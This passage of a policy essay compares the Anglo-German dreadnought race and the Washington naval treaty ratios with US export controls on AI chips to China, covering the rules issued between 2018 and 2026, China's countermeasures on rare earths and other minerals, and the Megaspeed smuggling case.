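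The letter writer objected that counting only dreadnoughts gave a false picture, because Britain also had a large fleet of older battleships. Figures that Echevarria takes from the historian Paul Kennedy support this, showing that Britain had 40 pre-dreadnoughts to Germany's 21 by the end of the race. But The Spectator (1909) itself favored having two British capital ships for every German one.

### Sixty percent, and two for one

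Churchill became First Lord in 1911 and replaced the two-power standard in a speech on 18 March 1912. He announced that Britain would keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany, as long as Germany kept to its existing naval law. The Admiralty had already been following this standard for some years. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, he also admitted that people had begun counting the United States "to provide a reason" for ships that Britain needed against Germany. Politicians had therefore sometimes chosen the fleet first and then found a standard to justify it.

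Churchill thought a 60 percent margin was too small for the navy as a whole, but he could accept it for dreadnoughts because Britain had an advantage in older ships. He expected the margin to rise as those ships lost their value. For every ship Germany added to its programme, Britain would lay down two.

| German programme over six years | German ships | British ships | British ships per German ship |
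|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 12 | 21 | 1.75 |
| Two extra ships | 14 | 25 | 1.79 |
| Three extra ships | 15 | 27 | 1.80 |

The overall ratio hardly changes from row to row, but each additional German ship puts Germany further behind than the last column suggests, because Britain builds two in response. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13 Progress*, one MP congratulated Churchill on accepting "two keels to one" in principle. This overstated Churchill's commitment, since the two-for-one rule applied only to German additions. The rule penalised Germany for exceeding a known programme, which a simple ratio target does not do.

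He also offered to cancel five British ships if Germany built none of its three in 1913. He said this was a greater loss than Germany could hope to inflict "in a brilliant naval action". Germany would save more than £6 million, and neither country would need to sign anything.

In the same speech, Churchill explained that governments compare navies by percentages in peacetime but should subtract in war. If fleets of 16 and 10 sink each other's ships one for one, the larger side has six left and the smaller has none. On that reasoning, a leader needs a surplus of ships, and the ratio is only a convenient way to express that surplus. If both fleets grow at a constant ratio, the surplus grows too, so at 32 to 20 the leader would have 12 ships left. A government could therefore have kept to the same ratio for years while demanding more and more security, without announcing a change.

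In February 1913 Churchill confirmed that Britain would have its 60 percent margin in completed dreadnoughts at the end of March, according to Hansard (1913).

### How Britain kept its lead

Britain met most of its targets by building ships. The chapter on the naval race in Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson's *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016) describes how Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head from 1904, made the competition as expensive as possible for Germany. Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy minister, had planned to compete only on the number of battleships and expected their design to stay much the same. Fisher wanted every new class to be bigger and better armed than the last, a policy he called "plunging". The cost of a battleship rose from £1.8 million for *Dreadnought* to £3 million for *Queen Elizabeth*, built eight years later.

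British naval spending rose by 32 percent between 1904–05 and 1913–14, to £48.7 million. German naval spending rose by 105 percent between 1905 and 1914, to 479 million marks, but was still only about half of Britain's. Germany also had to dredge its shallow harbours for the larger ships. Britain had raised new revenue through the "People's Budget" of 1909, while the German government struggled to raise taxes.

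One drawback of the strategy, as Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, was that the new type of battleship made earlier designs obsolete and so wiped out Britain's existing advantage. A leader that owns most of the older equipment has the most to lose when the technology changes. Fisher argued that British yards could replace ships faster than any other country's, and the figures for 1914 support his claim.

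Outbuilding rival navies depended on suppliers as well as money. Salisbury told the Lords in 1889 that Britain could have built ships earlier but could not make enough heavy guns for them. This bottleneck was much like the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that holds back Huawei today.

Diplomacy reduced the number of ships Britain needed. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Japan also destroyed most of Russia's fleet in the war of 1904–05. The agreements allowed Britain to concentrate its battleships in the North Sea, although Tirpitz had assumed that it would always have to keep many of them in distant waters. In the Mediterranean, Britain adopted a separate one-power standard "excluding France", according to the International Churchill Society.

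These settlements cost far less than battleships, but Rieser (2019) argues in *The German Naval Menace* that Britain made Germany less secure by aligning itself with France and Russia for its own safety. Germany's position had not changed relative to Britain alone, but it had become much worse relative to all the navies that might now oppose it.

British governments also looked for an agreed limit. In November 1908 an MP asked Asquith to propose proportionate cuts that would preserve Britain's relative position, according to Hansard (1908). At the 1907 Hague peace conference, Britain had tried to freeze warship building at a point that favoured it, and it negotiated with Germany on and off until the war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912. But it would not limit the size of ships. When Tirpitz asked privately in 1908 whether Britain would accept limits on ships and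 guns, Fisher rudely refused because he wanted no restriction on the part of the competition that Britain was winning.

Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, thinks the talks could not have succeeded because each side wanted terms the other could not accept. He dismisses later proposals for "naval holidays" as propaganda. That may be unfair to Churchill's proposal, which would have left the ratio almost unchanged and saved both countries a lot of money. Still, a pause suits the country that is ahead, and German shipyards depended on steady orders.

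### The temptation to strike first

Britain could also have met its target by destroying the German fleet. Under the 60 percent standard, each German dreadnought it sank would have reduced the number it needed by 1.6. Fisher raised the idea more than once with King Edward VII, who in the usual account told him he must be mad. Fisher wanted to "Copenhagen" the German navy, as Britain had done to the Danish navy in 1807, when it attacked the capital of neutral Denmark and took its fleet.

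No British government adopted the plan, but Germans had reason to suspect such a plan. In 1905 Lee, then a junior minister at the Admiralty, said publicly that the navy would get its blow in first, before the other side had read in the newspapers that war had begun. The historian Jonathan Steinberg later called the German fear of such an attack the "Copenhagen complex". Seligmann describes this fear as a regular theme of German popular culture, matched in Britain by bestselling novels about a German invasion. Early in 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the naval port of Kiel, and some parents kept their children home from school.

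The fear was reasonable on military grounds. German ships relied on conscripts who left after three years, and a new group arrived each October. Fleet commanders complained that their ships were ready for war only four months a year. After a war scare in 1911, Germany drew up a new naval law to correct this, which would add 15,000 officers and men but only a few battleships. Churchill estimated that it would put about four fifths of the German navy permanently on a war footing. He dropped his plans to cut spending and kept more British ships in full commission.

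Britain never attempted a surprise attack, but German fear of one thus contributed to a new round of escalation. This escalation was mild and limited to crews and readiness. Britain had little need to go further, because it was already winning by cheaper means. Rear Admiral Edmond Slade, a former head of naval intelligence, wrote in 1909 that the navy could easily stay strong enough to keep Germany from doing serious harm in home waters. He worried more about German raids on merchant shipping, which no ratio of battleships would have prevented.

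### Whether both countries could get what they wanted

Two rivals can both meet their ratio targets only if the product of the targets is at most 1. Tirpitz originally wanted two German capital ships for every three British, which he thought would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Britain wanted 1.6 ships for every German one. The product of these targets was about 1.07, so they were narrowly incompatible. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a committee of the Reichstag, the German parliament, that he could accept 10 German ships to 16 British, which lowered the product to exactly 1.

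Britain and Germany did not sign an agreement on the proportion. According to The Spectator, Churchill told Parliament in 1913 that the two governments were in practical agreement on it by "an independent coincidence of opinion". Mahnken and colleagues likewise describe the two countries as tacitly settling into a ratio of three to two.

With 60 German battleships and 90 British, Tirpitz would have had his two thirds, and Seligmann writes that Britain would have needed at least those 90 to be certain of victory. The two sides were further apart than these numbers suggest. Tirpitz thought the ratio would give Germany a fighting chance, while the Admiralty thought it would give Germany none. Tirpitz was also counting on Britain being unable to pay for 90 ships or find crews for them, and he intended to use that weakness to extract political concessions. Once it was clear that Britain could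 pay, a compatible ratio was easy to find because it no longer gave Germany any leverage.

By the outbreak of war, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (fast, more lightly armoured capital ships) built or under construction, and Germany had 26, according to Bönker. That ratio of 1.73 was above the British target. Germany had largely given up the naval race by then. In the winter of 1911–12 its government decided to give priority to the army, and it cut the number of capital ships it laid down each year from four to two.

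### How real the race was, and whether it led to war

Revisionist historians doubt that Germany drove British naval policy. They argue that the Admiralty worried more about France and Russia, whose fast armoured cruisers could attack British trade, and that Fisher planned to rely on torpedo craft and battle cruisers instead of battleships. On this view, the Admiralty cited the German fleet mainly to get money from the Treasury.

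Seligmann rejects this. He notes that British naval intelligence had been writing about the German danger since the start of the century, and that Russia was hardly a threat after 1905. By August 1914 Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships, all for service against Germany in the North Sea. In Bönker's account, fears of France and Russia shaped British policy until well after 1906, and Germany became a primary concern by 1908. The revisionists are therefore more persuasive about Fisher's early years than about the period of the 60 percent standard, when Churchill calculated British orders from German ones in front of Parliament.

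Historians also disagree about how far the arms races caused the war. Bönker says that the naval race did not cause the decision to fight in 1914, since Britain had won it years earlier and diplomats had learned to set it aside. But he thinks that losing it fed panic among German leaders about their country's place in the world, and that without that panic they would not have taken the risks they did in July 1914. Mahnken and colleagues find that the competition between the continental armies had a more direct effect on the outbreak and timing of the war. Echevarria treats the arms race as a result of the great powers' attempts to deter and intimidate each other.

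Tirpitz's change of position is the clearest evidence that defeat in the race could make a loser dangerous. While he thought his plan would work, he argued for peace, because he needed two decades to complete the fleet. Once the plan had failed, he began to favour war. Mahnken and colleagues report that in October 1913 he said a great nation should risk destruction in pursuit of its chief aim rather than give up its future without honour. He wanted to wait until the Kiel Canal had been widened, which was due in the summer of 1914, but not much longer, because new British ships would soon increase Britain's advantage. However, Tirpitz did not make the decision to go to war, and Germany's leaders had reasons on land that were at least as strong. His case supports the narrower claim that a successful lead can remove a rival's reason to be patient.

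### The Washington ratios

Britain gave up its lead after the war. The United States had begun a huge building programme that Britain could not afford to outmatch, and in 1921 an imperial conference settled for a navy no weaker than the strongest foreign one. In Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships, including many still under construction.

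The treaty of February 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller allowances for France and Italy. The parties agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit each later ship to 35,000 tons.

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships. It mattered to Japanese naval planners because they believed that an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender. By that rule, the Americans could not safely attack if Japan had 70 percent of their tonnage, since their fleet would be only 1.43 times the size of Japan's, but they could at 60 percent, when it would be 1.67 times the size. Japan's goal of 0.7 times the American tonnage and America's goal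 of 1.67 times Japan's could not both be met, because their product, 1.17, is greater than 1.

American codebreakers had read Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent, so Hughes could hold out until Japan accepted. The United States and Britain also made the ratio easier to accept by promising not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Without strong bases nearby, the American fleet would be weaker when it reached Japanese waters, which partly made up for Japan's lower tonnage. Asquith had made the same point about distance in 1909.

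For more than a decade the treaty stopped a competition in battleships that none of the three countries could easily afford. It worked partly because battleships were few, very visible and slow to build, so each government could check the others' totals. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies built many at the maximum permitted size. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It gave Japan close to 70 percent in these ships overall, but about 60 percent in heavy cruisers, the type its admirals most wanted.

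Many Japanese officers saw the lower ratio as a danger and an insult. The government had accepted the London terms over the naval staff's objections, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, opponents of the treaties gained power in the navy as well. Japan demanded the same upper limit for all three countries. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it was no longer bound by it after 1936.

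Leaving the treaty made Japan's position worse. The agreed ratio had not ended the rivalry, but it had restrained the United States as well as Japan, and American industry could build far more ships than Japan's once Congress decided to pay for them. Japanese planners estimated that they had about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941, the ratio they had wanted twenty years before, but would have only about 30 percent by 1944. Like Tirpitz, they saw a brief period in which fighting looked less hopeless than waiting.

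### What Britain could not cut off

Germany made its own steel, guns and ships, with Krupp supplying the heavy guns. Echevarria cites figures showing that German steel output grew by almost 1,500 percent while Britain's grew by 350 percent. If Britain had stopped all trade with Germany in 1909, German yards would still have had nearly everything they needed to build dreadnoughts.

Britain controlled some supplies on which weaker or more distant navies depended. Salisbury reminded the Lords in 1889 that steam cruisers had to return to port for coal every couple of weeks, and that most of the world's trade relied on British coaling stations. Britain could therefore deny coal to other navies in wartime and far from Europe, but this did not affect the size of the German fleet.

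Countries without their own dreadnought yards were more vulnerable. British firms built dreadnoughts for Brazil and the Ottoman Empire, among others. At the start of August 1914 Churchill seized two that were nearly ready for the Ottomans, who had paid for them partly through public donations. The seizure caused fury in Constantinople. The Ottoman Empire entered the war on Germany's side that autumn, although its leaders had been negotiating an alliance with Germany before they lost the ships.

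The United States had a stronger hold over Japan. It supplied most of Japan's oil, and it cut off that supply in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later, partly to clear the way to the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The embargo was far harsher than a chip control, because a navy cannot sail without oil, and it was imposed on a country that had already been fighting in China for four years.

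China today makes its own AI chips but still depends on a few foreign firms for the best chips and chipmaking machines. Washington can therefore slow China's AI build-up in peacetime by refusing export licences and persuading the Dutch and Taiwanese governments to do the same. Britain had no such option against Germany, and would have gained less from one. Its ratio was far below ten to one, so each German dreadnought prevented would have reduced the number Britain needed by fewer than two.

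## Chip controls and China's countermeasures since 2018

The United States has restricted China's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment since 2018, first by cutting off individual companies and then by limiting sales to the whole country. China responded mainly with protests and subsidies until 2023, when it began to withhold minerals that American industry needs.

### From single companies to a whole country

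In August 2018 President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act, which BIS still cites as its authority, as in its H200 rule (Federal Register, 2026). For the next two years the US government mostly acted against one company at a time.

| Date | Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Seven-year ban on American sales to ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment | ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea |
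| October 2018 | Licence requirement for sales to Fujian Jinhua, a new maker of memory chips | Its output threatened American companies that supply military chips |
| 2018–2019 | Pressure on the Dutch government not to let ASML ship an EUV machine to China | National security |
| May 2019 | Licence requirement for sales to Huawei | Alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran |
| May–August 2020 | Extension to foreign factories that use American tools to make Huawei's chips | Huawei was getting round the 2019 measure |
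| December 2020 | Near-ban on selling SMIC equipment for chips of 10 nanometres or below | Ties to the Chinese military |

None of these reasons refers to a lead. Trump lifted the ZTE ban after three months, once Xi Jinping had raised the case and ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine, so the United States was already bargaining with chip controls in 2018.

In these years Beijing acquired the means to retaliate but hardly used them. In 2020 it created a list of "unreliable" foreign companies and passed its own export control law. It also put another 204 billion yuan into its national chip fund in 2019.

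On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to restrict sales to China by product instead of by customer. An AI chip now needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. BIS also restricted equipment for Chinese factories making advanced chips, and American engineers needed permission to work there. BIS gave military reasons for the rules, but a Chinese search-engine company needed the same licence as a weapons laboratory. BIS revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

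China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony", and China filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were practising "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Two months later Chinese regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron.

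### New chips, new rules

Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits by designing the A800, which had the same processing power as its A100 but slower links, and therefore needed no licence. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed and added one for processing power per square millimetre of chip. It also extended the controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed the H20, with little processing power and fast memory.

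The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then restricted supplies that Chinese chipmakers needed: high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign companies make with American technology. The Bureau also added about 140 companies to its restricted list at the same time.

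After Huawei obtained millions of dies from TSMC through a Chinese proxy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) to stop such transfers. The rule required factories to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, for example because BIS had approved the designer.

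### Minerals in return

China's first serious countermeasure came in July 2023, when it announced that exporters would need licences to sell gallium and germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produces about 98 percent of the world's primary gallium. In October 2023 it announced controls on graphite, three days after the new American chip rule. In December 2024, one day after BIS's announcement, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

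The damage was limited. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. Rare earths gave China much more leverage, because carmakers and arms manufacturers need them for magnets and China processes most of the world's supply. In April 2025 China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them. The next month, a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week.

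The largest clash began on 29 September 2025 with what looked like a technical correction. BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary in which they owned at least half, to stop them from buying through affiliates it hadn't named. Thousands of Chinese companies suddenly needed licences.

On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its export-control list and claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. Officials would decide case by case on applications involving chips of 14 nanometres or below, or AI with potential military uses. The United States had claimed a similar authority over foreign factories since 2020, when it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

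Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent. He and Xi then agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the controls it had introduced in October until 10 November 2026, and its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States until later that month, but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year.

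A rule meant to close a loophole had led to Beijing's most serious countermeasure so far, and the countermeasure worked. Extending the restriction to many more companies was enough to make Beijing retaliate, whether or not it believed that Washington was pursuing a ratio or a lag.

### Chips that China did not want

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because of the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chip in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed itself and promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that this was part of the trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its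 revenue from H20 sales in China.

This time Beijing obstructed the sales. At the end of July, regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down, which Nvidia denied. They discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and in September told the largest ones to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. By November they had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for companies that did so.

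In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the much stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. BIS wrote the conditions into its January rule and, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), granted licences in May. Nvidia said the licences had attracted little interest. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

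Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reported that government documents showed approvals for very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Approval evidently did not guarantee delivery. Faisal writes that by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still earned $2.4 billion in a quarter from weaker chips in China.

Beijing was thus helping to preserve the American lead, since each H200 that a Chinese company did not buy kept that lead larger than the January rule required. Chinese officials accepted this because their goal was also relative in one respect. They wanted a smaller share of China's compute to depend on a country that could cut off the supply, and they could achieve that by buying fewer American chips as well as by making more Chinese ones.

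The Chinese government also funded the domestic chip industry. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than either earlier phase. Local governments supported Huawei and SMIC as well. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.

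### Megaspeed

Smugglers and cloud companies supplied the American chips that Chinese developers wanted. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, appears to have been important in both the smuggling and the rental of chips.

*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that a Singaporean company took over Megaspeed in November 2023 from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. BIS had extended its controls to Chinese-owned companies worldwide three weeks earlier. Four days after the takeover, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, according to McGuire, although it had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with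 $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese company Alibaba then committed to renting from it, lenders provided billions of dollars, and suppliers shipped chips without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, Grunewald writes. Renting them out was legal at the time, but American officials also suspect that a network around the company moved chips into China itself. *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times investigation in which officials put the total at about 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion. Most were H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia*. If the officials' total is right, the network moved more than a third as many chips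 as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

The authorities have yet to prove any of this in court. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. McGuire adds that the company kept receiving Nvidia chips from other customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. American controls did not ban sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers on Megaspeed's behalf.

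Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China, but McGuire complains that he would not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, a week after Huang's resignation, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its rule on rented compute. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

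The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company can rent roughly 760 of them before the data centre needs a licence. That is less than 1 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so companies can't evade the limit by spreading the chips over several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

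Under the rule, BIS will consider each application on its merits, without a presumption of denial, so the effect on Chinese developers depends on how officials use their discretion. This is milder than McGuire's description of the rule as prohibiting these rentals.

BIS gave two reasons. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, it said it wanted to prevent companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. In the rule itself it also listed military and intelligence dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.)

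One exemption fits the military reason much better than the goal of holding down China's share of world compute. Chinese companies may rent as many chips as they like to recommend products or videos, a use that BIS does not regard as the same kind of threat. A government that wanted to limit China's share would have no reason to exempt some of the largest users of compute. But the exemption is narrow, so a Chinese drug company that rented 1,000 H100s to study proteins would bring its data centre under the rule, even if it had no connection with the army.

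The rule's second part requires a licence for chip exports to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, which BIS considers likely smuggling routes. Controls that began with one Chinese telecoms company therefore now affect what Brazilian firms can buy for their own use. American-owned companies in these countries are exempt, but their suppliers must report the shipments, every month according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

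The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and promised countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

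Neither ministry named a countermeasure. The warning came days before another meeting between Trump and Xi (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), and the commerce ministry also asked for a return to consultation. It had made similar complaints in June, when it accused Washington of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026), and in October, when it objected to sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Such protests are routine and are weak evidence of what China will do. Its measures of December 2024 and October 2025 are better evidence, and both came within two weeks of an American rule.

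### Three bills in the defence bill

Congress wants to go further than the administration. In early December 2026, three bipartisan bills were on track to be included in the annual defence bill.

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
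| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron; allies have 150 days to adopt matching controls |
| Chip Security Act | Requires exporters to track the location or inventory of advanced chips and to report diversion |

The MATCH Act is the most far-reaching proposal. According to Roll Call, Washington would apply its own licence requirements to allied companies' machines if their governments did not adopt similar controls. McGuire says the act would end ASML's sales to China of all immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type that Chinese factories can still buy. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Dutch government has objected to the act. A cap that counted China's domestic production would eventually require the same restrictions.

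The bill's sponsors can justify it by pointing to SMIC's progress with DUV machines, so they do not need a ratio target. Negotiation also softened the text. According to Faisal, an earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the later one would require American permission.

Senate Democrats used Xi's state visit to Washington in September to demand votes on the bills. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". Beijing had already condemned the bills in July. Its embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, told Washington to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

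On 3 December Tim Scott gave the last consent the sponsors needed to add the bills to the defence package. Neither chamber had passed the final package by then. Within three days Senator Jim Banks, who leads on the AI Overwatch Act, again urged colleagues to pass it without delay, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). McGuire thinks all three bills will probably become law by the end of the year. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but leaders dropped a similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous bill.

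### Did the aim of a lead drive the widening?

The need to close loopholes explains most of the timing of the US chip controls. In October 2022 BIS set a processing limit of 4,800 units for AI chips, which it has never raised. Nvidia, Huawei's proxy and Megaspeed each found a way round the controls, and BIS issued a new rule after each discovery. It calls the November rule "a logical extension of existing controls", which is fair, because banning a Chinese company from buying 10,000 H100s achieves little if the company can rent them in Malaysia. Officials could have taken all these steps without caring how far ahead the United States was.

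A fixed limit lets the American lead grow as American chips improve. Nvidia's best chip in 2022, the H100, had 3.3 times the permitted processing performance, and the B200 had about 7.5 times two years later. Under the earlier practice of keeping a two-generation lead, officials would have raised the limit as American chips improved, but Sullivan announced the end of that practice three weeks before BIS set the limit. The relative goal therefore probably explains why the limit never moved, while the workarounds explain when BIS extended it to new products and countries.

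Military end use appears as a reason in nearly every rule, and it is more than a pretext. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported on purchases by institutions that Washington had tried to cut off. If officials cannot tell who will end up with a chip, they may have to restrict civilian buyers to keep it from the army. Concern about military use also explains the exemption for recommendation systems, but it does not explain why BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, when the chip was just as useful to the Chinese army as it had been in December. The conditions on the sales, such as screening remote users, address the risk of military use only if Chinese customers apply them honestly.

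Companies mostly lobbied against the controls. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing the GAIN AI Act. In September, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill, arguing that tracking would make foreign buyers distrust American products. Roll Call names Anthropic as the notable exception among AI companies. Lobbying can explain delays and concessions, including the H200 sales, but the government imposed the wider controls even though most of the industry opposed them.

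Trade bargaining is the best explanation for the loosening. Washington allowed H20 sales again as part of a deal over magnets, and lifted the rule on subsidiaries in exchange for rare earths. In the spring of 2025 it also stopped sales of chip-design software to China, then allowed them again a few weeks later when the two governments made progress on trade. Trade bargaining explains the November rule less well, since the rule came just before a summit and risked spoiling it. The rule may have been meant as leverage. The Treasury, which had led the trade talks with China, wrote it with the National Security Council, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that it was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. The Megaspeed scandal is a simpler explanation for the date.

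The loosening of chip controls in 2025 and 2026 shows that a government can pursue a relative goal without denying chips to its rival. The administration that sought "dominance" approved sales of the H20 and H200 to China, while members of Congress who also wanted to stay ahead of China concluded that it should get neither chip. An open-ended goal allowed both policies, but a binding ten-to-one target might not have.

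The episode is weaker evidence than it seems, because China bought so few H200s that the administration never saw American chips narrow the gap. If Chinese companies had bought the 850,000 that CNAS thought the rule allowed, they would have added about as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Officials who accepted sales in principle might then have changed their minds.

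### What the controls did to China

McGuire and others think the controls have slowed China, and their best evidence comes from the products that Washington restricted most tightly. No Chinese factory has an EUV machine from ASML. Huawei has been short of high-bandwidth memory, the main limit on its output, since the December 2024 rule. Chinese developers themselves complain about access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the bans troubled his company more than a lack of money did.

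Chinese companies bought more chipmaking equipment where controls were looser. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in October 2025 that they had spent $38 billion on equipment from the five largest foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. These purchases show that the restrictions left large gaps, as the committee argued. They also suggest that Chinese firms were stockpiling because they expected tighter controls, and every announcement of a future control gives them another reason to stockpile.

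Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specialises in China, argued in *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (2024) that the controls had sped up Chinese self-sufficiency. Chinese chipmakers used to prefer foreign tools, which were better and came with expert support, so domestic toolmakers had few demanding customers to learn from. The controls forced chipmakers and toolmakers to work together, often with Huawei organising them. Sales at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, doubled from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and people involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

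It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. The Chinese government founded its chip fund in 2014 and set targets for domestic production in 2015, years before the ZTE ban, so some of Naura's growth would have come anyway. After 2018, the behaviour of private companies changed. While Alibaba and ByteDance could buy Nvidia's chips, they had no commercial reason to help Huawei improve an inferior one.

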